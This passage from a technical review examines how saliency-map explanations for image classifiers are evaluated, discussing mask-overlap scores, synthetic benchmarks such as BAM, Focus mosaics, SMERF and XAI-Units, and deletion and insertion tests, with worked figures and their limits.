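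With $p$ at 0.9 and $h$ at 0.6, the factor is 1.5, so a map that had a 50% chance of being faithful now has a 60% chance. With $p$ at 0.5 and the same $h$, the factor is about 0.83, so a high score slightly lowers the chance that the map is faithful. An $h$ of 0.6 is realistic, since the baseline that always points to the centre scored 69.5% on the PASCAL photographs. On those images, a hit is evidence of faithfulness only if the evaluator is already more than about 70% sure that the network uses the object.

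A high score is more reliable as evidence about the network. Suppose the map has a 50% chance of being faithful and $h$ is again 0.6. A high score then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5×0.6 = 0.8 if the network uses the heart and 0.5×0.6 = 0.3 if it uses the marker. However, this inference requires some prior trust in the saliency method, and the evaluator often set out to test that method.

### Moving the map while accuracy stays the same

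Baniecki and colleagues argue that comparisons with masks primarily measure the quality of the model, not of the saliency method. To demonstrate this, they trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a large collection of labelled chest X-rays, and fine-tuned it in two opposite directions. One version learned to keep its Grad-CAM maps inside the radiologists' masks, and the other learned to keep them outside. The loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, was

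$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \lVert g(f,x) - T(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong labels. In the second, $g(f,x)$ is the saliency map of network $f$ for image $x$, scaled from 0 to 1, $n$ is the number of images with the finding, and $T(x)$ is the target. In the inside version, the target is 1 for every pixel inside the mask and 0 elsewhere, and the outside version reverses these values. A pixel inside the mask with a saliency of 0.2 adds 0.64 to the squared difference in the inside version and 0.04 in the outside version. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the maps matter relative to the labels, and Baniecki and colleagues set it to 1.

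They fine-tuned on the CheXlocalize test images and scored the results on the dataset's 234 development images. The table shows two findings, atelectasis and enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest).

| Finding | Network | AUC for the label | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Tuned inside | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | Tuned outside | 0.83 | 0.03 |
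| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Tuned inside | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Tuned outside | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM hit the mask in 93% of cases for one network and never for another with the same architecture and AUC. The hit rate therefore can't be a property of Grad-CAM alone. The CheXlocalize paper had already cautioned that its benchmark couldn't separate the effect of the saliency method from that of the model.

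The differences in hit rate are much too large to be chance, even though only 80 of the development images show atelectasis. The AUCs are less precise, with a standard error of roughly 0.03 at this sample size, so tuning could have slightly reduced accuracy without being detected. The rise to 0.87 in both tuned networks probably has nothing to do with the maps. Only about 3% of the original training images had an enlarged cardiomediastinum, compared with 45% of the images used for tuning, so tuning gave both networks useful additional training on this finding. Baniecki and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed. Their starting values also differ from the Stanford group's, which they attribute to possible differences in how the two teams trained the networks and computed the maps.

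Tuning changed other saliency maps less. In a larger experiment, Baniecki and colleagues tuned three architectures with four saliency methods, leaving out Grad-CAM because it is specific to convolutional networks. The difference in rank accuracy between the inside and outside versions was mostly 0.10 or less. The largest difference, 0.243, was for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. The two versions of that transformer had nearly identical AUCs, 0.724 and 0.723. But for a DenseNet with Integrated Gradients, rank accuracy differed by only 0.012, while the AUC was 0.759 for the inside version and 0.605 for the outside one. Rank accuracy and hit rate aren't directly comparable, but Grad-CAM on a DenseNet may well be an extreme case.

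### Whether the tuning changed the network or only the map

The tuned networks may have learned to rely on different parts of the X-ray. In that case, Grad-CAM could have been right about both, and the hit rate measured a real difference between models, as Baniecki and colleagues argue. Or the networks may have kept using the same evidence while only their maps changed. Then the hit rate measured neither the quality of the model nor the faithfulness of the map. The experiment doesn't settle this, because similar AUCs are compatible with both explanations. It would have helped to alter the masked region and compare how much each network's output changed.

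Training can shift what a saliency map highlights without removing the network's reliance on a shortcut. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, added a circle, square or triangle to the background of dog photographs, with a different shape for each of three breeds. They then tested the trained networks on photographs with matching shapes, no shapes and misleading shapes, and measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the breeds.

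| Network | Matching shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| GAIN, trained through its Grad-CAM maps | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| ISNet, trained through relevance propagation maps | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

GAIN relied on the shapes almost as much as the standard network did. Bassi and colleagues trained their ISNet to reduce the saliency outside a mask of the dog, using maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. It did not rely on the shapes, and it did about as well as a standard network trained on photographs without the shapes (0.556). *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds that networks such as GAIN could learn to produce Grad-CAM maps with no saliency on the background while the background still influenced their decisions.

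This is possible because a bright Grad-CAM cell over the dog can contain information from a shape in the corner.

Training through Grad-CAM is sometimes more effective than this. In a similar test on faces, GAIN's score fell from 0.886 with matching shapes to 0.633 with misleading ones, while the standard network's fell from 0.974 to 0.398. The training apparently reduced GAIN's reliance on the shapes but didn't eliminate it. GAIN also has a different loss function from the one Baniecki and colleagues used. Tuning may have changed the evidence their networks used, the maps, or both.

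### Better localization without a clear gain in faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on the same networks. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained a second version with an additional goal, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which rewards the network if flipping or cropping an image changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but neither network was trained on the outlines.

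The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. To measure faithfulness, they restored pixels (insertion) or removed them (deletion) in order of saliency and recorded the network's confidence. They also ran a similar test that removes whole regions.

| Measure | Baseline | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
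| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

CGC clearly improved localization, but results on the other measures were mixed. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. Results were also mixed for individual tumour types. For meningiomas, deletion and region removal improved but insertion got worse. For gliomas, insertion improved but region removal got worse.

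This is good evidence that a gain in localization needn't come with a consistent gain in faithfulness, but weaker evidence that faithfulness stayed the same. Insertion and deletion each rose by 0.05, less than their standard deviations across the five groups (0.06 to 0.07). The two networks may also differ in how much damage to an image lowers their confidence. A network whose confidence stays high when much of the image is missing will score higher on both measures, even if its maps are no more faithful. The equal rises in insertion and deletion fit that explanation.

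The pituitary tumours show that a network can classify images accurately even when its saliency maps localize poorly. Both networks classified over 94% of these tumours correctly, but the baseline's maps hit the tumour only 7.13% of the time and had a mass accuracy of 3.21%. CGC raised these figures only to 12.67% and 5.11%. The paper gives no chance levels, so the low scores may be partly due to the size of the tumours or the coarseness of the maps, whose cells were 32 pixels wide.

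Yet the baseline's maps scored better for pituitary tumours than for the other two types on both deletion (0.07) and region removal (0.91). Perhaps they correctly highlighted evidence outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier research that predicted tumour type in this dataset from non-tumour information, including anatomy and the choice of slice. But the network might also stop predicting "pituitary" whenever a large part of the image is missing, which would produce good scores on both tests whatever the map highlighted. The low insertion score (0.43) is consistent with this second explanation. Akter and colleagues don't claim to know whether the network used features outside the tumour.

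They tested one dataset, one architecture and one saliency method, with one random seed. They also didn't measure whether CGC achieved its purpose of making the maps more consistent under flips and crops. They recommend reporting that consistency, localization and faithfulness separately, including any disagreements between the measures.

### Whether better overlap means a better model

If overlap shows that a network uses the right evidence, networks with more overlap should do better when a shortcut stops working. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues initially expected this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken either front to back or back to front. In the training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one direction, and in the test images most came from the other. A network that relied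 on the direction would therefore do worse than chance on the test.

The standard network had an AUC of 0.20, and its Integrated Gradients maps had an IoU of 0.05 with boxes around the pneumonia. The researchers also tried several training methods that use the boxes to discourage reliance on anything outside them. One method, ActDiff, makes the network's internal representation of an image similar to that of a copy with the pixels outside the box shuffled. It raised the AUC to 0.68, but the IoU fell to 0.02. Another, GradMask, penalizes gradients outside the box. It raised the IoU to 0.08 but the AUC only to 0.49, which is about chance.

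In a similar test with enlarged hearts and two hospitals, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and IoU. But a network trained on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled had the highest AUC, 0.77, with an IoU of only 0.38. ActDiff had an AUC of 0.73 and an IoU of 0.58. This difference in AUC is within the variation between training runs.

Viviano and colleagues came to doubt whether saliency maps can reveal when a network has learned the wrong features. The pneumonia result is weaker support for this than it first appears. If the boxes cover a tenth of the image, randomly chosen pixels would have an IoU of about 0.05, so most of these maps may have been no better than random. If so, we can't tell whether the networks ignored the pneumonia or the maps failed to show that they used it. A network could also detect the beam's direction from the area inside the box, and so use the shortcut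 without looking outside. In artificial images where the shortcut was a small square placed away from the evidence, overlap and AUC did rise together.

The researchers acknowledge that their datasets were small and that the training and test images differed greatly. Overlap may therefore reveal more about a model when the shortcut has a definite location outside the mask and the saliency map is good enough to show it.

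### Where mask scores are useful

A mask score measures plausibility directly, though how well depends on what the annotators marked. A developer could reasonably use the score to predict whether radiologists will find the maps sensible, as long as nobody presents it as a measure of faithfulness.

Low scores can also point to shortcuts. In a train photograph from Stalder and colleagues, every saliency method they compared highlighted the tracks, and they suggest that the network had learned to associate tracks with trains. The COVID-19 maps of DeGrave and colleagues often highlighted the shoulders as well as the laterality markers. When the researchers moved the collarbone region of an X-ray to the top edge of the image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. An evaluator with thousands of images can't look at every map, but can use mask scores to find the maps with the most saliency outside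 the object, and then test whether the highlighted features affect the prediction. This approach misses shortcuts that are inside the mask or that the saliency method doesn't highlight.

In some applications, faithfulness hardly matters. If a radiologist uses the map only to find a lesion, a map that reliably points to lesions is useful even if the classifier relied on something else, and the localization score measures that usefulness. But the map should also be compared with networks trained to locate lesions. Baniecki and colleagues mention a chest X-ray study that made this comparison, and suggest that segmentation models may be the more appropriate tool.

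Mask scores can also help compare saliency methods if they all explain the same fixed network. Since the network's evidence is the same for every method, a difference in scores can't come from a difference between models, the way it did in the experiment with the tuned DenseNets. But the ranking may differ for another network. On the COCO photographs, Stalder and colleagues' method had the highest soft IoU of the six methods they tested with VGG-16 (31.6%), but only the third highest with ResNet-50 (27.4%).

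Comparing saliency methods on the same network also doesn't establish that a higher score is better. Suppose that 70% of a network's evidence for an enlarged heart comes from the heart and 30% from a hospital marker. One method divides its saliency in those proportions and has a mass accuracy of 0.70. Another puts 95% of its saliency on the heart and scores 0.95. The second method scores higher because it leaves out most of the network's reliance on the marker as a shortcut. An evaluator would need separate evidence that the network relies on the heart and not on the marker before treating the ranking as a measure of faithfulness.

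## Test images whose important regions are known by construction

Evaluators can't tell from an ordinary mask what a network used, but they can decide what it has to use if they control the training images. Suppose every picture labelled 1 contains a white square, no picture labelled 0 does, and the two groups are otherwise alike. A network that labels new pictures correctly must be responding to the square. The software that drew the square also stored its position, so nobody has to mark it by hand.

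Researchers either control the data, as in this example, or build the network so that only part of the image can affect the output. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen such proposals for images. In twelve of them, the correct answer is still a mask that marks each pixel as important or unimportant, so the usual localization scores apply. But each construction needs its own evidence that the mask shows what the network used.

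### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of COCO photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination, so neither the object nor the scene gives a clue to the other. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images, and then removed each part in turn to check what the networks relied on.

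| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each network depends on the part it has to name. The scene network did slightly better without the objects, which suggests that the objects had some effect on it. Yang and Kim claim only that the object matters more to one network than to the other.

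Their first score is the average saliency on the object's pixels for the object network, minus the same average for the scene network. A saliency method that gives a dog's pixels an average of 0.6 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network scores 0.4. A method that gives them an average of 0.5 for both networks scores 0, even if its map for the object network looks excellent. Grad-CAM scored highest of the saliency methods. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, barely changed as the dog became less important, and the dog's edges always remained visible.

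The other two scores measure false positives. The first tests whether a pasted object gets less saliency in the scene network's map than the scenery it covers, and Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. For the second, Yang and Kim adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to an image hardly changed the network's output. Most methods still gave the dog much more saliency than the scenery it replaced in over 80% of images, and Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were again the exceptions. Yang and Kim say this is partly because some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, multiply by the pixel values, so a visible object changes the map even if it doesn't change the output.

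The plain gradient did well on both of these tests but poorly on the first, so the ranking of methods depends on which score is used, even within one dataset.

Yang and Kim also trained ten networks to classify scenes, varying how useful the dog was. In the first, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, and removing them cut the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. In the last, dogs appeared in all ten scenes, and removing them cut it only from 95% to 93%. The change across the series looks more like a single step than the general decline they describe. The loss was 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six kinds of scene, and close to zero when they appeared in seven or more. The series tests whether a method can distinguish an important dog from an unimportant one, but it hardly tests finer distinctions.

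### Mosaics of several classes

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) tests saliency methods on mosaics of four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Two photographs show the target class, such as cats, and two show other classes. The saliency method explains the score for "cat", and the Focus score is the share of positive saliency that falls on the two cat photographs. This is relevance mass accuracy with half the image as the reference region, so the chance level is 0.5. Mosaics require no pasting or new training, and the only annotation needed is a class label for each photograph.

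These are the average scores for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on two of the four datasets they tested:

| Saliency method | Cats and dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.97 | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

To check that the score depends on the network, Arias-Duart and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. Grad-CAM's average score fell from 0.94 to 0.49. Randomizing only the last layer lowered it to about 0.5. Grad-CAM also scored higher when the two target pictures were next to each other, so the researchers placed the pictures at random.

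The grid pointing game is a similar test. *Greedy PIG* (2023) describes it as a grid of images from different classes, in which the highest saliency should fall in the quadrant of the class that the map explains. In a two-by-two grid with one image per class, a uniform map would put 25% of its saliency in that quadrant.

Both tests assume that the evidence for a class comes only from the pictures with that label, but an ordinary network can use the other pictures too. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM had a Focus of only 0.49 for "peacock". Some of the misplaced saliency was on a round patch on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. In another mosaic, where the patch was hardly visible, Focus was 0.82. Arias-Duart and colleagues interpret such cases as biases in the network and recommend using mosaics to find them. They may well be right, in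 which case the low score is not evidence against Grad-CAM.

Many networks combine evidence from the whole image into one score per class, so a faithful map can lose points here, as it did with the enlarged heart and the hospital marker. If the peacock pictures contribute 14 to the "peacock" score and the iguana pictures contribute 4, a faithful map has a Focus of 14/18, or 0.78, while a map that leaves out the iguana's patch has a Focus of 1.

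Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested an extreme case using mosaics of two similar dog breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. Focus was much lower for these mosaics than for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars. A low score can be due to either the network or the saliency map, so they advise reading it together with the network's accuracy.

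They also extended the score to negative saliency, which marks evidence against a class. One of their measures, specificity, is the fraction of saliency on the non-target pictures that is negative. Every method averaged below 0.6 on ImageNet mosaics with ResNet-50. A good method wouldn't necessarily score higher, though, because if a picture of a car has no effect on the "tabby" score, its saliency should be zero, not negative.

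Changing the network can prevent the other pictures in the grid from affecting a class score. An ordinary network processes the whole grid at once, and its final layers can draw on every part of it. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduces a setting called DiFull, in which each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part of a network that turns features into class scores. The "peacock" score from the first cell then depends only on that cell, so any saliency elsewhere must be an error of the saliency method. An extended version of the paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), also includes DiPart, a more natural setting with only partial control over which inputs can affect the score.

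DiFull guarantees that the other cells don't affect the class score, but it doesn't show which pixels matter within the correct cell. A map that highlights the sky behind the peacock could still score perfectly.

### Planted features and reassigned labels

Planting a feature in an image gives a more specific region to test than a quarter of a grid. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) changed the labels of natural images and added a visible manipulation that depended on the new label. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list five manipulations: blurring, a change of brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise and a watermark. A network has to use the manipulation to reach high accuracy on these images, and the main score is the share of saliency within the manipulated region.

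A researcher can take photographs of birds, label each one 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and stamp a watermark on every photograph labelled 1. The birds then don't predict the label, so a network that ignores the watermark will be right about 50% of the time on new photographs, however good it is at recognising birds.

Accuracy can then show how often the watermark decides the answer. Imagine each test photograph both with and without the watermark. If the network gives the same answer to both versions, the coin toss makes that answer right half the time. If the watermark switches the answer in the right direction, the network is right either way. Let $q$ be the share of photographs on which that happens, and let $b$ be the best accuracy possible without the watermark. The expected accuracy $a$ is then at most $q + (1-q)b$, so

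$$q \ge \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

With random labels, $b$ is 0.5, and a network with an accuracy of 95% must depend on the watermark for at least 90% of the photographs. The researcher could also label photographs of two kinds of bird by kind, then flip the labels of a randomly chosen 20%. A network can then reach 80% accuracy from the birds alone, so the guaranteed share falls to 0.15/0.20, or 75%. If the researcher flips no labels, a network might reach 95% by recognising the birds, and its accuracy would not show that it depends on the watermark.

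The bound applies to the network's answer on pairs of images, so it does not settle which region is important in a single photograph without a watermark. In that case, the watermark's absence is the evidence for label 0. The natural reference region is where the watermark would have been, but many saliency methods have nothing to highlight there. If the watermark can appear anywhere, the network has to use the whole photograph to rule it out, so no small region is correct.

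### Rules that combine several objects

Labels that depend only on a watermark follow a very simple rule, but a real classifier may combine several features. Kim and colleagues built the SMERF benchmark to test saliency maps in that case. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives twelve combinations.

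The researchers labelled the combinations according to seven rules and trained a separate network on each. In the two simple rules, the label depends only on the large box or only on the letter. One complex rule gives the label 1 only when both boxes are present. Another works like this:

| Large box | Small box | Letter | Label | Correct region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Any | 1 | Both boxes |
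| Present | Absent | Any | 0 | Large box |
| Absent | Any | A | 0 | Letter |
| Absent | Any | B | 1 | Letter |

They then tested each network on new images of every combination that its rule covers. Accuracy was at least 90% for each combination and usually close to 100%. Checking each combination is a stronger test than checking overall accuracy, because a network that had learned a different rule would fail on at least one combination.

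A method succeeds on a combination if more than half of its saliency falls on the relevant objects. For the simple rules, most methods passed this threshold on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and two related methods did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a neutral input, succeeded on every combination tested for both simple rules. Scores fell when irrelevant objects were present, even though the rule stayed the same.

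Complex rules were much harder. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT had averages just above the threshold, and Grad-CAM's average fell more sharply. With one exception, every method failed on at least one combination for each complex rule. For the rule in the table, 13 of the 15 methods and variants did worst on images with the large box and the letter B but no small box. Most of them gave more saliency to the letter, which the rule ignores in that case.

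The black background probably raises some methods' scores. Black pixels have the value 0, so any method that multiplies by the pixel values gives the background a saliency of exactly 0, whatever the network does. If an image contains only the two boxes and the large one decides the label, a map that copies the image scores 100/116, or 0.86. This may be why Integrated Gradients did so much better than the plain gradient. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result fell far below the threshold, even for the simple rules.

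The design may also be unfair to Grad-CAM. For the complex rules, the main experiments used a network with four convolutional layers, each halving the height and width of the grid. A map from the last layer would have at most 4 by 4 cells, each covering at least 256 pixels. The two boxes together cover 116 pixels, so a Grad-CAM map could put at most 116/256, or 45%, of its saliency on them. It would fail whenever the boxes are the correct region. The networks for the simple rules had one fewer convolutional layer and therefore finer maps, so part of Grad-CAM's drop on the complex rules may come from the coarser grid rather than the complexity of the rules.

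### Rendered scenes and hand-built networks

Computer graphics can produce objects that look less artificial than white boxes while recording which object each pixel belongs to. In CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark that Arras and colleagues used, a network answers questions about scenes of simple three-dimensional shapes. The question determines which objects count as relevant. If it asks for the colour of the small cube, the reference region could be that cube. But the network also has to establish that the other objects are not small cubes, so some saliency on them could be faithful. A correct answer doesn't show how the network dealt with those objects.

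Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured how much each part of an object affects a network's output instead of choosing the relevant parts in advance. Their dataset, *FunnyBirds*, contains rendered birds, with a different combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail for each class. The researchers remove one part, render the bird again and record the change in the class score. If the score is 8 for the complete bird, 3 without the beak and 7.5 without the tail, the beak has an importance of 5 and the tail 0.5. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, this was the only one of the sixteen proposals to derive the correct answer from interventions. The results reflect the network's actual behaviour, including anything it has learned by mistake. Removing one part at a time can still mislead, because if a network can recognise the bird from either its beak or its feet, the score may hardly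 change when only one of them is removed.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) controlled the network more fully by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each one performs a single known operation. They used these networks like the unit tests that programmers use to check individual parts of a program. One network adds up its inputs with fixed weights, and another gives a positive answer only if all its inputs are true. The inputs are short lists of numbers instead of images, but the saliency methods tested are the same.

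Such tests can reveal very specific faults. In one network, an input of 0 affects the result, as a heart rate of 0 should affect a medical prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the input always gives an input of 0 no importance, and this method had a mean squared error of 11.9, while Integrated Gradients had none. In another test, the default version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library, had an error of 62.9 on a network where DeepLIFT should have had none. The error fell to 0 when Lee and colleagues followed the procedure in the original DeepLIFT paper.

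For images, XAI-Units places geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and trains the networks in the usual way. In the balanced version, every shape appears equally often on every background. In the imbalanced version, some shapes appear more often on particular backgrounds, so the networks can use the background as a shortcut. The table shows the share of saliency on the shape.

| Saliency method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
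|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

All three methods reacted to the change in the data, which is encouraging. But nobody knows how much each network relied on the background in the imbalanced images, so a map with a lower share of its saliency on the shape could be more faithful than one with a higher share. The transformer's lower scores on balanced images are also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers lack the built-in preference for local features that convolutional networks have. The transformer might really respond more to the background, or the saliency methods might work less well on it.

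### How far the benchmarks agree

The sixteen benchmarks in the review covered 32 saliency methods between them, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that different studies ranked different methods first. They note the irony that these benchmarks were meant to settle disagreements between saliency methods. Most of the studies didn't analyse the earlier benchmarks, so the lack of agreement had gone largely unnoticed.

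Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM were tested most often, in eleven studies each. Their results on three of the benchmarks above show how much a method's performance can vary between benchmarks.

| Test | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Focus, ResNet-18 on ImageNet (chance 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| BAM, difference between the two networks | Behind Grad-CAM | Best saliency method |
| BAM, added dog with almost no effect | Usually highlighted | Highlighted less often |
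| SMERF, simple rules | Passed on average | Passed on average |
| SMERF, complex rules | Just passed on average | Larger drop |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that performance depends heavily on the model and the dataset. The details of the benchmarks point to more specific causes, including the size of the target and the background. In BAM the pasted object is between a third and a half the size of the scene, and in Focus the target covers half the mosaic, so coarse maps can still score well. SMERF's small box covers only 16 of 4,096 pixels. A black background helps methods that multiply by pixel values, while the dog added in BAM penalizes them.

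The choice of scores can also affect which saliency method is recommended. Grad-CAM had the best average in Arias-Duart and colleagues' study of ImageNet mosaics, but Fresz and colleagues reused the mosaics and recommended layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP. The two studies used different networks as well as different criteria. Most of the new scores require negative saliency, which Grad-CAM doesn't provide in Fresz and colleagues' comparison.

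The review finds more agreement at the bottom of the rankings, because some methods never came first in any study. It suggests that these methods may be unreliable. That seems too strong for the less common ones, since 13 of the 32 methods appeared in only one study and had only one chance to come first. The conclusion is more reasonable for a method that failed to come first in eight or nine studies.

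Researchers can also check a benchmark by including networks whose explanations are part of their design, since these explanations should score better than ones computed afterwards. Two of the studies included such networks, but in the one by Fresz and colleagues, the built-in explanations did not score better. The reviewers think this is because the mosaics are a reliable reference only when the network is very accurate. If so, a surprising ranking can indicate a problem with the benchmark rather than the explanation method.

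### Whether the network uses only the intended region

Controlling the data makes a network likely to use the planted region, but doesn't always prevent it from using something else. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a set of handwritten digits with grey patches in the corners. The shade of the patch depends on the label in the training images and is random in the test images. The digit is the intended region, but a network trained in the ordinary way could learn to use the patch instead. A faithful map would then highlight the patch and score badly.

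The checks in BAM and SMERF would catch a mistake as large as that, because accuracy would fall sharply on some of the test images, but they can miss smaller effects. Suppose a network gives the label 1 whenever its score is above 0. The large box raises the score to 4, and adding an irrelevant letter lowers it to 3. The label never changes, so the network has perfect accuracy and appears to ignore the letter. But most saliency methods explain the score, not the label, so a map with some saliency on the letter would be correct. It would help to measure how much the score changes when only the irrelevant object changes, much as FunnyBirds does for parts of a bird.

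An absent object also complicates the choice of correct region here. Under the SMERF rule where the letter matters only when the large box is absent, an image with a large box and no small box is labeled 0 because the small box is missing. Kim and colleagues treat the large box as the correct region. But the network must also have used the absence of a small box anywhere on the black background, so the large box is only part of the evidence. Saliency on the letter is still an error, but a score below 0.5 is a less certain sign of failure.

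DiFull and the hand-built networks don't have this problem, because their structure determines what can affect the output. Their weakness is that nobody uses such networks in practice.

### Whether the rankings carry over to other networks

A hospital that wants to explain its X-ray classifier needs a saliency method that works on X-rays, but these tests use simpler, artificial images. Yang and Kim concede that a method that does well on BAM may still fail on real images. They argue that the test is still useful because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. Kim and colleagues similarly describe their scores as a rough, optimistic upper bound on real-world performance. Every method they tested did worse on stadium backgrounds than on black ones, which supports this view.

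But simple tests aren't always easier. One of Lee and colleagues' tasks contains features that cancel each other out. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and only 0.060 on a network trained for the same task. They think training spreads the cancellation over many units, which makes the gradient less likely to vanish. Sampling Shapley values, which tries many combinations of inputs, had less than a third of the error of Integrated Gradients on the hand-built network (0.055) but about the same error on the trained one (0.068). Someone choosing a method for the trained network based on the hand-built result would have wrongly expected Sampling Shapley values to do much better.

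Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance. They argue that only synthetic models are guaranteed to behave as intended, and that the operations they test, such as interacting or conflicting features, also occur in real applications. They include trained networks for comparison and don't claim to offer a definitive ranking. This is a reasonable defence of using the tests to find faults, but it doesn't justify choosing a method for a particular classifier because it ranked first in these tests.

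Even changing the classifier's architecture can affect how saliency methods compare. On photographs of indoor scenes, Arias-Duart and colleagues found a Focus of 0.82 for Grad-CAM and 0.60 for layer-wise relevance propagation with the VGG-16 network. With ResNet-18, the two were almost equal, at 0.92. Mosaics help here because an evaluator can build them from the classifier's own test images and run them through that classifier. In the review, only five of the sixteen proposals could be adapted to a user's own data in this way, and all five combine image blocks in a fixed arrangement. The hospital could therefore learn whether a method tends to highlight the right X-ray in a grid of four, but not whether it highlights the right part of a single X-ray.

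## Testing the model's behaviour without a reference region

An evaluator can test a saliency map on an ordinary image, without a mask, by removing the pixels the map ranks highest and recording how the classifier's output changes. If the classifier relied on those pixels, its confidence should fall. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) recommends such tests because a map can score well on them by highlighting evidence that a person wouldn't have outlined, such as the road in a photograph of a car.

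### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test starts with the complete image and the network's probability for the class it predicted. The evaluator sets a batch of the highest-scoring pixels to a fixed value, such as black, runs the network again and records the new probability for the same class. After repeating this until no pixels are left, the evaluator plots the probabilities against the share of pixels removed and computes the area under the curve. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell early.

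Suppose the evaluator removes 20% of the pixels at a time, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$0.2\times\Big(\frac{0.9+0.1}{2}+0.5+0.3+0.2+0.1\Big)=0.32$$

If removing the pixels in a random order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the area is 0.50, so the map beats a random order by 0.18. The area means little without this comparison because it also depends on how confident the network is. If all the probabilities were half as large, an equally good map would have an area of 0.16, and the random order would have an area of 0.25.

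For insertion, the evaluator starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues hid pixels differently in the two tests because each method causes its own errors. If the evaluator restores an oval region on a plain grey canvas, its sharp edge may lead the network to classify it as a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but it works badly for deletion because a good network can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

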